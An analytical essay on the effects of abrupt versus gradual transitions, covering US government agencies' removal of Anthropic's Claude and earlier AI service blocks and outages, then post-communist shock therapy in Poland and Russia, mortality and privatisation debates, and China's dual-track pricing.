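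The BBC reported on 5 October that the Pentagon had stopped using Anthropic's products. According to *美 국방부·앤트로픽 갈등⋯'클로드' 퇴출* (정, 2026), a Korean summary of that report, the department had aimed to finish by the end of August and was about two months late. The delay seems to have been shorter, since 5 October is less than six weeks after 27 August. The Pentagon was no more than about a week late for its revised deadline of 29 September.

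If it had removed 90% by 26 August, the first 90% took 180 days and the last 10% took up to 40 more. At the earlier pace, the last 10% would have taken 20 days.

The accounts conflict more sharply over Maven. Michael said in September that all the Maven and Palantir work had moved "months ago". The BBC's sources, as relayed by a Taiwanese article (吳, 2026, *不配合「所有合法用途」 美國防部「完全停用」Anthropic Claude AI工具*), said that the military was still using Claude in early October, including in operations against Iran. Both accounts could be true if the October use was outside Maven, in the tenth of the work that Michael said had yet to move. But the article describes Claude as part of the military's main intelligence and data systems, where it helped to sort satellite and drone images, which sounds a lot like Maven. Michael had reason to make the move look smooth, and the BBC's sources were anonymous. The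 October use is easier to accept than the claim that Maven no longer relied on Claude by then, because Michael himself said that the removal was incomplete.

Early forecasts were mostly too pessimistic. Joe Saunders, who runs the defence contractor RunSafe Security, told Reuters that certifying a replacement system could take 12 to 18 months. The whole removal took about seven months. Saunders may have meant entirely new systems, whereas much of the Pentagon's work was putting a different model into a platform it already had. The Pentagon may also have hurried its approvals. Ticong cites a closer estimate from Defense One, that finding and deploying a replacement would take three months or longer.

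Rival suppliers also helped. OpenAI announced a deal for the military's classified networks within hours of the ban, and xAI had already agreed to one. In the spring, a contractor told Reuters that xAI's Grok often gave inconsistent answers to the same question. By September, Michael said, Maven's users liked the newer versions of ChatGPT better than Claude and found Grok much faster. Neither statement rests on a published test, and the rival models had half a year to improve between the two. Replacing a system may therefore do less harm if the change can safely wait for the next generation of models.

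Michael also said that the Pentagon's reliance on a single model would have been a mistake even without its dispute with Anthropic, because the supplier could have fallen behind its competitors. The department now uses several models, which should make losing any one of them easier to cope with but would not help if it lost them all.

### The agencies that stopped at once

Civilian agencies also had six months to remove Anthropic's tools, according to FedScoop's *NASA chatbots, Treasury coding, OPM drafting*, but several stopped using them within days. About 100 Treasury engineers had been writing code with Anthropic's products, and a spokesman said their move to alternatives had "proceeded easily". They switched to OpenAI's Codex and Google's Gemini, and tried out Grok. The Office of Personnel Management stopped using Claude shortly after the announcement and expected no effect on its work,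 because it was still trying Claude out.

At the State Department, thousands of employees used an internal chatbot, StateChat, to summarise, draft and translate. The department replaced the model behind it, Claude Sonnet 4.5, with OpenAI's GPT-4.1. The chatbot kept running, but Defense One's *StateChat users move to older AI model as State dumps Anthropic* (2026) reports that GPT-4.1's training data ended in May 2024, 13 months before Claude's. Employees who had set up custom versions of the chatbot on Claude had until 6 March, a week after the order, to move to something else. A source told FedScoop that the ban had shown that the department was right to build StateChat on more than one model.

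The withdrawal was more disruptive at the Department of Health and Human Services, which shut off its general Claude service and moved staff to ChatGPT and Gemini, as Reuters reported in *State Department switches to OpenAI as US agencies start phasing out Anthropic* (2026). According to The Hill (2026), thousands of employees had only a few hours to save their chats and coding projects. Even a day's notice would have been easy to give and would have let more of them save their work.

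The health department stopped the chatbot immediately but left the embedded systems running while it waited for instructions. In an email that FedScoop obtained, it told its divisions' technology chiefs to work out which systems depended on Anthropic and what could replace them, but not to change anything yet. NASA, which had one Claude chatbot in a pilot and another planned, said it would meet the six-month deadline.

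These agencies had little trouble partly because many had barely begun to depend on Claude. FedScoop reviewed the 2025 AI inventories of 20 agencies and found that about half mentioned Claude or Anthropic. Many of the known uses were meant to save staff time. The comparison with the Pentagon shows that an organisation can lose a drafting or coding assistant overnight without much visible damage when a rival product is ready, but it cannot show that stopping at once is harmless, because the agencies that did so were probably the ones that could do it most easily. They also had a political reason to say that all was well, and none published figures on output or errors.

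The Department of Veterans Affairs would have been a harder test because its cybersecurity centre used Claude, through another company's product, to review possible attacks. The department did not tell FedScoop what it planned to do.

### Blocks, retirements and outages

Italy provides better measurements, though from a time when people had hardly begun to rely on chatbots. At the end of March 2023, its data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' data, and the company blocked ChatGPT in the country for about four weeks. In *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (2023), the economists David Kreitmeir and Paul Raschky compared programmers in Italy with those elsewhere in Europe, using the daily activity of more than 8,000 users of GitHub, a site where people store and share code. They found that Italian output fell by about half in the first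 two working days and then recovered.

The recovery may mean that programmers had learned to work without ChatGPT, or that some of them had regained access to it. Kreitmeir and Raschky also found that more people in Italy were using tools that get around internet blocks.

Their later paper, *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (2024), reported different results, using data on more than 36,000 users. After the block, less experienced programmers in Italy briefly produced more and better code, while experienced programmers became less productive at routine tasks. The beginners may have been losing time to a tool they could not yet use well. ChatGPT was only four months old then, so few of them had lost old skills or built their work around it. A similar block today could have a very different effect.

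When OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025, it removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT without warning. GPT-5 was more capable, but many users protested, some because they were attached to GPT-4o's manner and treated it as a companion. OpenAI restored GPT-4o for paying customers within days. A replacement that does the same tasks better is evidently not enough for people who depend on a system for other reasons.

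OpenAI retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT again in February 2026, this time with two weeks' notice. It said that only 0.1% of users still chose the model on a given day. With hundreds of millions of users, that was still hundreds of thousands of people, probably the most attached ones. They protested again, but this time OpenAI went ahead. Nearly everyone else had switched during the half year when both models were available, although OpenAI had also encouraged the switch by making GPT-5 the default and charging for access to GPT-4o.

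Outages come closest to an immediate shutdown, because they give users no time to prepare. On 10 June 2025 a routine update cut many of OpenAI's servers off from their network, and ChatGPT and the company's service for developers worked only partly for more than ten hours. Qiang Cheng, Pengkai Lin and Yue Zhao found in *Does Generative AI Facilitate Investor Trading?* (2024) that trading volume fell during earlier ChatGPT outages. The fall was larger for companies that had just released news, which suggests that some investors were using ChatGPT to interpret the news and held off trading without it.

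Investors and most office workers can wait if they expect a service back by the afternoon. Their losses over a few hours are a poor basis for estimating the harm from a shutdown of several months, which could be greater as postponed work piles up, or smaller as people find other ways to do it.

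## What did the sudden removal of central planning do?

On 1 January 1990 Poland began to free its prices, open its borders to trade and cut subsidies to state firms. Russia freed most of its prices two years later. Poland's economy was soon growing again, but Russian output collapsed, and by 1994 male life expectancy there was more than six years lower than in 1989. Economists still disagree about how much of the harm came from the speed of the change and how much from other problems at the time.

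### What planners did for firms

Planners matched suppliers with customers, so a factory manager did not have to look for either. They could also punish managers who failed to deliver. *Disorganization* (Blanchard and Kremer, 1997) points out that a firm often knew of only one supplier for an important input and only one buyer for its product.

Officials also funded firms' investment. *Creating a Market Economy in Eastern Europe* (Lipton and Sachs, 1990) describes managers who negotiated with ministries over new investment and lost little if it failed. Bankruptcy was almost unknown. Firms therefore wanted to invest without limit, and official prices were too low to bring demand down to what the economy could produce, so shortages were chronic.

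Firms protected themselves by making as much as possible in-house. A shoe company would make its own cardboard boxes, and during the food shortages of 1976, officials let factories raise farm animals to feed their workers. Plants in Polish state industry averaged 378 workers, compared with about 80 in a sample of Western economies. There were few small, specialised firms to step in when a supplier failed.

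Some countries had less central planning left to remove than others. Polish planners had been allocating fewer and fewer goods since the early 1980s, whereas central allocation lasted until 1990 in Czechoslovakia and Romania. Polish farmers had also kept their land after the Second World War, and private farms covered 77% of arable land.

### The case for doing everything at once

Polish consumer prices rose by 60% in 1988 and 257% in 1989. A government led by Solidarity, the trade union movement that had opposed the communists, took office in September 1989. Its advisers David Lipton and Jeffrey Sachs proposed a "sudden and comprehensive jump to a market economy" in *Summary of the Proposed Economic Program of Solidarity* (1989) and promised that shortages would disappear within months. Leszek Balcerowicz, the finance minister, led the team that designed the actual programme.

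Lipton and Sachs's economic argument was that the reforms depended on one another, and they called the transition a "seamless web". If a government frees prices but keeps printing money, it gets more inflation. If it cuts off credit while prices are still artificial, it can't tell which firms should close. Foreign competition can stop a domestic monopoly from overcharging, but only if importers can buy foreign currency freely.

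They could also point to earlier partial reforms. In the 1980s the communist governments of Poland and Hungary gave managers more freedom without making them compete, and managers used it to raise wages and invest carelessly. Private firms became legal but could often get materials only through bribes or on the black market. Some state managers set up their own private firms, sold them scarce goods at the low official price and resold the goods at the black-market price.

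The political argument was that a new government can do unpopular things only for a short time. In an interview with the IMF (2017), Balcerowicz called the period after the 1989 breakthrough one of "extraordinary politics", when people were more willing than usual to accept radical change. Lipton and Sachs feared that if reform started slowly, workers, managers and officials in declining industries would unite to block the rest of it. They also doubted that career planners could manage a delicate, phased programme.

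Both arguments assume that waiting would not have kept the old system working. That was a reasonable assumption in Poland in 1989, when inflation was that high and firms could not get supplies.

The argument that reforms depend on each other is much stronger for prices, money and trade than for ownership. Lipton and Sachs expected privatisation to take many years, and wanted the government to control wages and investment in state firms in the meantime. Poland's shock therapy suddenly changed how firms bought and sold, but the country sold its large firms slowly.

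### When a fall in income is not a loss

Lipton and Sachs warned that official statistics would exaggerate the cost of reform, and used a simple model to show why. Suppose shops have 100 loaves to sell at an official price of 1 zloty, and customers have 125 zlotys to spend on bread. Excess demand is the share of that money that can't be spent because the bread runs out, which here is 25 zlotys out of 125, or 20%. Customers can afford 125 loaves on paper, but they have to queue for the 100 available, and in the model they waste time worth 20% of the bread.

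If the price then rises to 1.25 zlotys, the queues disappear. Measured real income falls by 20%, from 125 loaves to 100, but customers take home as much bread as before and no longer spend time queuing.

The model adds everyone's gains and losses together, so it doesn't show who loses. A pensioner with plenty of time and little money might have preferred the queue. But the prediction about shortages came true quickly. According to survey figures that Blanchard and Kremer cite, 62% of Polish firms said in October 1989 that shortages of supplies or workers were limiting their production. The share fell to 37% in January 1990 and 10% by April.

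### Why supply chains broke

By the same reasoning, the Soviet republics should have gained even more, because their prices were at least as distorted. Instead, by 1996, official GDP in ten of the fifteen republics had fallen to less than half its 1989 level. Much business had moved off the books, but a study that adjusted for this still estimated that output across the former Soviet Union fell by 35% between 1989 and 1994.

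A long supply chain can fail even when each firm in it is fairly reliable. Suppose twenty firms must deliver in sequence before a tractor reaches a farm, and each has a 95% chance of delivering on time. If the failures are independent and any one of them stops the chain, the chance that the tractor arrives on time is 0.95^20, or about 36%. If each firm were 99% reliable, it would be about 82%. A small drop in reliability at every firm can therefore stop most of the output, though stockpiles would soften the effect for a while.

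Blanchard and Kremer's theory explains why, even without accidents like these, suppliers might choose to stop delivering although everyone together would be better off if they carried on.

In the model, a product might pass through eleven firms before it sells for 1,000 roubles. The unfinished product is worthless outside the chain, and the courts are too weak to enforce contracts made in advance. Each firm has to buy its input and do its work before it bargains with the next firm, which knows that the seller has no other buyer. Each pair splits the gain equally, so the second-to-last firm gets 500 roubles, the firm before it 250, and so on back to the first firm, which can expect about one rouble. The first firm can't pay more than that for its raw material. If the owner of the material can sell it elsewhere for two roubles, he will, and the economy loses a product worth 1,000. Under central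 planning, an official would have ordered him to deliver the material to the first firm.

Bargaining can also fail because a firm doesn't know what its suppliers' other options are worth. Suppose a state firm needs parts from four suppliers, and each supplier has another use for its part, worth anywhere from nothing to the part's full value to the firm. Output is highest if all four deliver, but the firm can't tell whether a supplier who asks for more money is bluffing. The firm's most profitable offer is 80% of each part's value, and the chance that all four accept is 0.8^4, or about 41%. Even counting what the suppliers produce when the deal fails, average output is a quarter lower than if all four always delivered.

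A firm can lose its key workers just because each fears that the others will leave. Suppose output per worker drops by four-fifths if the firm has to replace any of them, and each must decide whether to leave before knowing what the others will do. Their outside offers range from nothing to 1% more than they would earn if everyone stayed. Average output is 92% of the maximum with two key workers but only 21% with three, because each then has more colleagues who might leave, and so more reason to leave.

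Western firms face these problems too, but they can usually find another supplier, sue over a broken contract or rely on a partner who wants their business next year. Firms in the former Soviet Union had few of these options. New suppliers took time to set up, and many buyers had no cash to pay on delivery. Everyone expected state firms to close or change suppliers, so there was little point in staying on good terms with them. In Blanchard and Kremer's account, the mere expectation that better firms will eventually appear can cause existing ones to collapse before replacements are ready.

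### Complex industries fell further

If this theory is right, output should have fallen most for goods that need many different inputs. Blanchard and Kremer checked this with figures for 159 goods in nine countries, seven of them former Soviet republics, mostly from 1992 to 1994. Their complexity index is 0 for an industry that uses a single input and approaches 1 for an industry that uses many inputs in equal amounts. Cotton products score 0.19, bread 0.34 and medical equipment 0.94.

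Output fell by 46% on average, and by more for complex goods. The estimates imply that output of a good as complex as medical equipment fell by 13 to 34 percentage points more than output of one as simple as bread, depending on which other factors are taken into account.

Part of this gap could arise because complex goods are often durable, and people put off buying machines and furniture in any recession. The smaller estimates allow for this. The index is also crude, since it ranks logging as more complex than railway equipment, but random errors of that kind usually make an effect look weaker than it is. The result is good evidence that broken supply chains did harm, though it leaves most of the average fall unexplained.

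Surveys of Russian industrial firms give a sense of when supplies mattered most. Firms could name more than one limit on their production:

| Limit on production | 1991 | 1992 | 1993 | 1994 | 1995 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortage of materials | 82% | 46% | 23% | 19% | 22% |
| Too little demand | 4% | 51% | 41% | 48% | 47% |
| Shortage of money | 18% | 45% | 62% | 64% | 64% |

Shortages of materials were worst in 1991, before Russia freed its prices. Planners were losing the power to enforce deliveries by then, but markets had not yet replaced them. After 1992, more firms complained about customers and money. Between 1992 and 1995, Russian firms lost only about 4 to 6% of their working hours to complete stoppages for lack of materials. Firms that were short of parts may have slowed down without stopping, which this figure would not include.

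The three complaints are hard to separate, because a firm without money can't pay its suppliers, who then stop delivering. In *Disorganization and Financial Collapse*, Marin and Schnitzer studied 165 barter deals in Ukraine in 1997 and found the same pattern as Blanchard and Kremer. Marin and Schnitzer argue that barter helped firms trade when nobody could enforce a debt, because goods handed over in advance served as a kind of hostage. In *Disorganisation or Self-Organisation?*, Recanatini and Ryterman (2000) also accept that the loss of coordination reduced output, but think it doesn't fully explain how firms responded.

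In central Europe, disorganization did much less damage. From 1992 to 1996, between 3% and 11% of firms in Poland, Hungary and the Czech Republic reported shortages of materials, about as many as in Western Europe. In Lithuania the share reached 43%. Blanchard and Kremer speculate that the Soviet republics suffered more because planners had made them more specialized and because Western firms were too far away to help.

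Blanchard and Kremer's model implies that a government can sometimes prevent a collapse by promising to support state firms for a time. The model may also help explain why output rose in China, which kept some delivery quotas. But Blanchard and Kremer opposed such subsidies for eastern Europe because they thought the taxes needed to pay for them would slow the growth of private firms, and that politicians might be unable to end the subsidies except all at once.

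### Was Russia's reform really shock therapy?

According to official statistics, Polish GDP fell by a little under a fifth over 1990 and 1991, while Russian GDP fell by around two-fifths between 1990 and 1998. *The universal shape of economic recession and recovery after a shock* (Challet, Solomon and Yaari, 2018) compared 23 countries whose recessions had lasted at least three years, which excluded Poland because it recovered too quickly. Russia's GDP in current dollars did not regain its earlier level until 2006, though this date is only rough because the measure depends heavily on the exchange rate.

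The official figures probably overstate both falls. Communist statisticians exaggerated growth, and some of the output they counted was of little use. Lipton and Sachs quote a Polish journalist who described coal being used to make electricity, electricity to make steel, and steel to mine coal. Ending such production lowers GDP without making consumers poorer. But nobody has suggested that correcting for these problems would bring Russia's record close to Poland's.

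Defenders of fast reform argue instead that Russia did not carry it through. The IEA's *Balcerowicz* (2002), a free-market institute's summary of a paper by Balcerowicz, reports his claim that the countries most committed to market reform had performed best. Russia freed most prices at once and gave away state firms much faster than Poland did, but it kept supplying state firms with cheap credit and took years to bring inflation down. It was therefore more radical than Poland about ownership but less radical about money. Both critics who blame Russia's troubles on too much speed and defenders who blame too little can find evidence in its programme.

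Committed reformers may also have done well because their starting conditions made reform easier. Before any results were in, Lipton and Sachs wrote that prospects looked best in the countries furthest west, including Poland, Hungary and Czechoslovakia. These countries were close to rich customers, and most of their people wanted to join Western Europe. Lipton and Sachs saw no such consensus in the Soviet Union, which broke up just before Russia's reforms began. A comparison of Poland with Russia can't separate the effects of policy from these differences.

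Much of the disruption in Kyrgyzstan seems to have arisen inside the country. In a 1993 survey of firms there, 57% of food-processing firms named shortages of materials as their main problem. Industries that got more of their materials from abroad did not complain of shortages more often than others. This casts some doubt on the explanation that the shortages came from the new borders the Soviet break-up put across supply chains, rather than from any fault in the reforms.

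### Why did so many Russian men die?

Errors in GDP statistics can't account for the rise in deaths. Male life expectancy in Russia fell from 64.2 years in 1989 to 57.6 in 1994, and female life expectancy fell by 3.3 years, as Brainerd and Cutler (2005) report in *Autopsy on an Empire*. Premature deaths among Russian men rose from 1,113 per 100,000 in 1990 to 1,875 in 1994, according to *Geographical divides in male premature mortality in the CEE–FSU European region*. By contrast, life expectancy in Poland, Czechia and Slovakia rose steadily from 1990, according to *Regional mortality disparities in Central and Eastern Europe 2000–22*.

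Brainerd and Cutler tested six explanations for the rise in deaths against data from several countries and from Russian households. Drinking contributed, especially to deaths from accidents, suicide and murder, and so did stress among people who saw a bleak future. Worse health care, changes in diet and material hardship did not account for the rise, and a large part of it remained unexplained.

*Preventable mortality in the Russian Federation* cites other research that identifies alcohol as the chief cause. The timing fits, since deaths fell abruptly in the mid-1980s, during Mikhail Gorbachev's campaign against drinking, and started rising again in the late 1980s, before any shock therapy. Some of the men who died in the early 1990s may have been heavy drinkers whom the campaign had kept alive for a few years. If so, comparing the early 1990s with the late 1980s makes the reforms look deadlier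 than they were.

However, the fact that men drank more doesn't show whether the reforms were to blame, because the reforms may have changed their lives in ways that led them to drink more.

### The dispute over mass privatisation

Stuckler, King and McKee (2009), in *Mass privatisation and the post-communist mortality crisis*, compared death rates among men aged 15 to 59 across the post-communist countries from 1989 to 2002, and blamed mass privatisation for raising them. They counted a country as a mass privatiser if it moved at least a quarter of its large state firms into private hands within two years, using vouchers and giveaways to insiders. After controlling for price and trade reforms, changes in income and other differences between countries, they found that these programmes were associated with a 12.8% rise in male death rates (95% confidence interval 7.9 to 17.7).

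Stuckler and colleagues suggested that men died because they lost their jobs, since male unemployment rose by 56% with mass privatisation. They found that the link between privatisation and mortality was not statistically significant in countries where more than 45% of people belonged to a club, union, church or other social organisation.

Even if the estimate is right, a 12.8% rise is less than a fifth of the increase in Russia's rate of premature death between 1990 and 1994, so most of the extra deaths would need another explanation.

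The World Bank's *Mass privatization and mortality* recounts The Economist's objection that Poland went through shock therapy without a rise in deaths like Russia's. This is a good argument against blaming shock therapy as a whole, but a weak one against Stuckler and colleagues, who blame mass privatisation, because Poland did not privatise its large firms quickly. Czechia is a better counterexample because it distributed shares in state firms to its citizens through vouchers, and its life expectancy rose.

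The economists John Earle and Scott Gehlbach tried to reproduce the result in a letter to the Lancet, *Did Mass Privatisation Really Increase Post-Communist Mortality?* (2010). They concentrated on the former Soviet Union, because Stuckler and colleagues had found no such link in central and eastern Europe. They made three changes:

- They recoded which countries had carried out mass privatisation, because the published data did not match the published definition.
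- They allowed a year or two for the policy to affect deaths.
- They controlled for long-term trends in each country's death rate.

Any one of these changes greatly weakened the link between privatisation and higher mortality, and any two removed it. With a two-year delay and controls for trends, privatisation even appeared to lower mortality. Controlling for trends can hide a real effect that builds up slowly, so these results do not prove that privatisation was harmless. But an estimate that disappears after two reasonable changes is weak evidence of harm.

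Gerry, Mickiewicz and Nikoloski (2010), in *Did Mass Privatisation really increase post-Communist male mortality?*, also found problems with the data and the assumed timing. They accepted that social conditions can affect health, but concluded that the evidence did not support the claim that mass privatisation increased male mortality.

Earle also disputed the proposed cause. In a column for CEPR, a network of economists, he described data on nearly every manufacturing firm that Hungary, Romania, Russia and Ukraine had inherited from socialism. He and his co-authors compared privatised firms with state firms in the same industry and year, and found no systematic job losses after privatisation. Firms that went to foreign owners usually hired more people. In Russia, firms that went to domestic owners became less productive and made less, but kept slightly more workers than they would have under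 state ownership.

Earle and Gehlbach (2010) looked at regions within Russia and found no evidence that privatisation had raised mortality there in the early 1990s. Their paper, *Mass Privatisation and the Post-Communist Mortality Crisis*, criticises an earlier article of the same title.

### Twenty towns with one big employer

National and regional averages cannot show whether the people who died were those privatisation had affected. *The effect of rapid privatisation on mortality in mono-industrial towns* (Azarova, Irdam and colleagues, 2017) compares twenty Russian towns that each depended on one large employer. In ten, the state had transferred at least 90% of the employer's shares within two years, while in the other ten it had transferred less than half in any two-year period. The researchers matched the towns on conditions around 1991 that help predict mortality, such as death rates,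 pollution and access to doctors.

Interviewers went door to door in 2014 and 2015, asking residents about their parents, siblings and husbands, and gathered full details of 12,086 men. In the towns with fast privatisation, 10.6% of these men died between 1992 and 1998, compared with 9.3% in the other towns. After adjusting for age, education, work, marriage, hardship, smoking and drinking, Azarova and colleagues estimated that men's death rate was 13% higher where privatisation was fast (95% confidence interval 1 to 26%). The estimate for women was 18% higher, but far fewer women had died, so the difference could easily be due to chance.

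The result is more convincing because death rates in the two groups of towns did not differ between 1985 and 1991, before privatisation. They also did not differ among relatives who had spent most of the 1990s elsewhere.

The study still has weaknesses. Residents had to remember their relatives' habits from more than twenty years earlier, and families with no survivors could not take part. Healthy people may have left the worst-hit towns. Towns that privatised quickly may also have differed from slower ones in ways that the matching missed. The lower end of the confidence interval is close to zero, so even a modest bias could matter.

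This is still better evidence than the comparison of countries, and it points to a cause that Earle's employment figures don't rule out. Large Soviet employers ran housing, clinics, canteens and nurseries. Private owners usually dropped these services, and local councils could not afford to replace them properly, so workers could lose their medical care even if they kept their jobs.

Azarova and colleagues do not claim that privatisation was the only cause of the deaths or a rival explanation to alcohol. When they accounted for drinking, smoking, hardship and marriage, the gap between the towns shrank from 17% to 13%. They also discuss the political scientist Daniel Treisman, who blamed the rise in deaths on a fall in the price of vodka between 1990 and 1994, but they had no local vodka prices to test this. Cheaper vodka could explain much of the national rise, but it would explain the gap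 between the towns only if prices had fallen further where privatisation was fast.

Russia freed prices in the same way in all twenty towns, so the study measures the effect of privatising quickly but does not show whether Russia should have freed prices more slowly.

### What economists agree on, and what they don't

Hardly anyone now disputes that the former Soviet Union suffered an enormous number of extra deaths, but estimates vary with the period and the death rate researchers treat as normal. Azarova and colleagues cite an estimate of 7 million extra deaths in the post-Soviet states between 1990 and 1995. IZA World of Labor's *The mortality crisis in transition economies* gives a figure of 10 million for all the former communist countries of Europe between 1990 and 2000. It identifies acute stress as a main cause, and reports that life expectancy in much of the former Soviet Union did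 not return to its 1989 level until 2013.

There is also broad agreement that the old system was failing and that Poland's reforms quickly ended its shortages. Whether Poland needed to move so fast is more controversial. Osiatyński (2023), in *TINA and alternative strategies for Polish economic transformation*, rejects the common belief that there was no alternative in 1989 and 1990, and presents evidence that people considered one at the time. This shows that the government had a choice, but not that the alternative would have done less harm, because it was never tried.

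Writers still disagree about the effects of free-market reform across the region. In an article republished by ZNetwork, Kristen Ghodsee describes the decline in most of these countries as longer and deeper than the Great Depression, and blames it on free-market policies. *In Defence of Shock Therapy* (Basharzad, 2025) answers critics by contrasting Poland with Belarus, which reformed much less. But Belarus doesn't clearly support either side, because Challet and colleagues found that the shape of its slump and recovery resembled those of Lithuania and Latvia, which reformed much more.

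The hardest question about Russia is whether, by 1992, the government could still have removed central planning more slowly. A government can phase out a plan only while it can still make firms follow it, and four in five Russian firms were already short of materials in 1991.

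## Did gradual transitions do less harm?

China began to dismantle its planned economy at the end of 1978 and was still doing so in the 1990s. *How Reform Worked in China* (Qian, 2002) reports that GDP grew by about 9% a year for 22 years and that life expectancy rose from 64 in the 1970s to over 70 in the late 1990s. China is the strongest case for gradualism, but speed alone can't explain how countries fared. The Soviet Union also tried to reform gradually in the late 1980s, and its supply chains broke down, while Vietnam freed most of its prices at once in 1989 and had no recession.

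### Two prices for the same steel

Economists call the Chinese method *dual-track pricing*. Farms and firms still had to deliver fixed quantities to the state and could still buy fixed quantities of supplies, both at planned prices. Once they had met their quotas, they could sell the rest of their output at market prices. In *Reform without Losers* (2000), Lawrence Lau, Yingyi Qian and Gérard Roland showed how this could make some people better off and nobody worse off.

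Suppose a steel mill has to deliver 100 tonnes a year to a tractor factory at a planned price of 50 yuan a tonne. The mill could make another 20 tonnes for 70 yuan a tonne, but it would lose money selling them at the planned price. A private workshop would pay up to 110 yuan a tonne. If the government lets the mill sell its extra steel freely, the mill and the workshop might agree on 90 yuan. Each then gains 20 yuan a tonne, and the tractor factory still gets its steel for 50.

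If the government frees the price of all steel instead, the mill makes the same 20 extra tonnes. But the factory now has to pay 90 yuan for each of its 100 tonnes, an extra 4,000 yuan in total.

| Change in yuan a year | Mill | Workshop | Tractor factory | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dual track | +400 | +400 | 0 | +800 |
| All steel prices freed | +4,400 | +400 | −4,000 | +800 |

The total gain is the same because it comes entirely from steel that nobody made before. The dual track changes only how that gain is divided. The mill owes the same 100 tonnes however much it produces, so the old quota acts like a fixed tax and doesn't discourage the mill from producing more.

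Planners often sent goods to the wrong place, and resale can correct this. Suppose another factory has the right to buy a tonne of steel for 50 yuan, but the steel is worth only 60 yuan to it. If it may resell the steel for 90, it makes 40 yuan instead of 10, and the steel goes to a buyer who values it more. Qian describes inefficient suppliers who paid better firms to fill their quotas, and workers who kept subsidised housing from an old employer while working for a new one.

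"Without losers" means that nobody does worse than under the plan, but the plan had treated some people badly. Chinese farmers, for example, still had to sell grain to the state at low prices. State purchases of grain barely changed, from 47.8 million tonnes in 1978 to 50.5 million in 1988, while the total harvest grew from 304.8 million to 394.1 million. Planned coal deliveries rose from 329 million tonnes in 1981 to 427 million in 1989, while coal outside the plan more than doubled, from 293 million to 628 million. Most of the extra coal came from small rural mines. In steel, the big state firms produced most of the extra output, so the method could also change how existing firms behaved.

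### How China nearly freed its prices at once

China's leaders twice came close to abandoning this approach. *How China Escaped Shock Therapy* (Weber, 2021) reconstructs the debate from documents and interviews with economists who took part. Both camps wanted more markets. The "package reformers" wanted to free prices together, while their opponents wanted to start with surplus output and less essential goods, then move towards the core of the planned economy. According to Noema's *How China Avoided Soviet-Style Collapse*, the package reformers also wanted to calculate the proper starting prices. This seems inconsistent with leaving prices to the market, and the dual track made it unnecessary because buyers and sellers could discover prices while planned deliveries continued.

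According to Boston University's *Webinar Summary* of a talk by Weber, Premier Zhao Ziyang set up an office in 1986 to prepare to free prices. Economists who favoured the dual track persuaded him to drop the plan. Two years later Deng Xiaoping, China's most powerful leader, called for a "big bang". That summer China had its first runaway inflation since the 1940s, and Deng backed down.

The announcement caused some of the inflation. FEPS's *Armchair economics defeated*, an article about Weber's book, explains that people knew the dual track was about to end and rushed to buy goods before prices rose. A government that phases out low prices therefore has to announce the last step carefully, even if it took the earlier steps slowly.

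Weber sees 1988 as a narrow escape from a Russian-style collapse. That year's inflation is weaker evidence for this than it looks, because it came before the government had freed the remaining prices. Supporters of shock therapy expected prices to make one large jump and thought tight control of money would keep it from turning into lasting inflation, but China never tested this.

The gradual approach did not prevent unrest either. By 1988 inequality was rising quickly and corruption was widespread, and popular anger contributed to the protests that the government crushed around Tiananmen Square in June 1989. Market reform then stalled until 1992.

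### When supplies leak out of the plan

In the steel example, somebody has to make the mill deliver its 100 tonnes. *The Transition to a Market Economy* (Murphy, Shleifer and Vishny, 1992) models what can happen if nobody does. Under the partial reform it describes, producers can sell to private firms at any price, but state firms can still pay only the official price. Supplies then go to private firms even when state firms would make better use of them.

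Suppose furniture makers offer the mill 60 yuan a tonne for steel that is worth 70 to them. The tractor factory would pay more, but by law it can't go above 50. If nobody enforces the quota, the mill sells to the furniture makers. For each tonne it diverts, the mill gains 10 yuan and the furniture makers gain 10, but the factory loses 70, for a net loss of 50. Diverting sixteen tonnes would cancel the 800-yuan gain from the extra steel. The loss would be larger if the factory had to stop work and farms went without tractors.

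Shleifer and Vishny (1991) argued that something like this was happening in the Soviet Union. From 1988 the government largely stopped enforcing the plan but kept official prices far too low. Lithuanians refused to sell meat to Russians at those prices, and so did Russian farmers. This would explain why Russian firms' shortages of materials were worst in 1991, before the government freed prices. On this account, much of the damage people associate with shock therapy began during a failed attempt at gradualism.

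*Corruption and Resource Allocation Under China's Dual Track System* uses price and transaction data from 769 state firms, and finds that officials in China also routinely diverted cheap planned goods to the market between 1980 and 1989. This differs from the harmless resale in Lau, Qian and Roland's model, where the factory entitled to the steel keeps the profit. If an official sells the steel first, he takes the profit and the factory is left short of steel.

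Bramall, in *Chinese Transition Paths*, objects to the phrase "reform without losers" because the gap between state and market prices created a class of people who grew rich by buying from the state and selling on the market. He traces much of China's later inequality of wealth to this gap. Che and Facchini (2007), in *Dual track reforms*, show that where the state's control is incomplete from the start, people can write contracts that exploit the two prices, which may make the economy less efficient or leave some people worse off.

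Even so, the state kept collecting its grain and coal. Corruption made the Chinese reform less fair and less efficient than the theory implies, but it did not interrupt the supply of basic goods.

### Who worked outside the state sector?

Jeffrey Sachs, who had advised Poland on its shock therapy, thought China succeeded mainly because most of its people were farmers. Sachs, Woo and colleagues (1994) argue in *Structural Factors in the Economic Reforms of China, Eastern Europe* that subsidised state workers in both China and Eastern Europe refused to leave their jobs, even for industries where they would have produced much more. China could keep them in those jobs and build new industries with farm workers, who had no subsidies to lose.

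Sachs and Woo (1997), in *Understanding China's Economic Performance*, put about 18% of Chinese workers in state enterprises, compared with more than 85% of Soviet workers in state enterprises outside farming. If a government paid 100 yuan to protect each state worker and collected the money from all other workers, each of them would pay about 22 yuan with 18 state workers and 82 others, but about 567 yuan with 85 state workers and 15 others. This understates the Soviet problem, because nearly all Soviet farm workers also had guaranteed jobs.

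Soviet and eastern European leaders tried to copy the Chinese approach in the 1980s. Once state firms had more freedom, they hid profits and paid less tax, while governments still guaranteed nearly everybody a job. Tax receipts from state firms fell in China as well, but the government there guaranteed jobs to far fewer people.

China's reform was also less gradual than its reputation suggests. In roughly 30 months, the government replaced collective farms with family plots for about 790 million people (81% of the population). Sachs and Woo point out that growth was fastest where reform went furthest, and conclude that China grew despite its gradualism. Qian considers it a myth that farm reform was China's only success, because most growth came from industry and services. He is right about where the growth occurred, but many workers in those sectors had come from the farms, so the two explanations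 are compatible.

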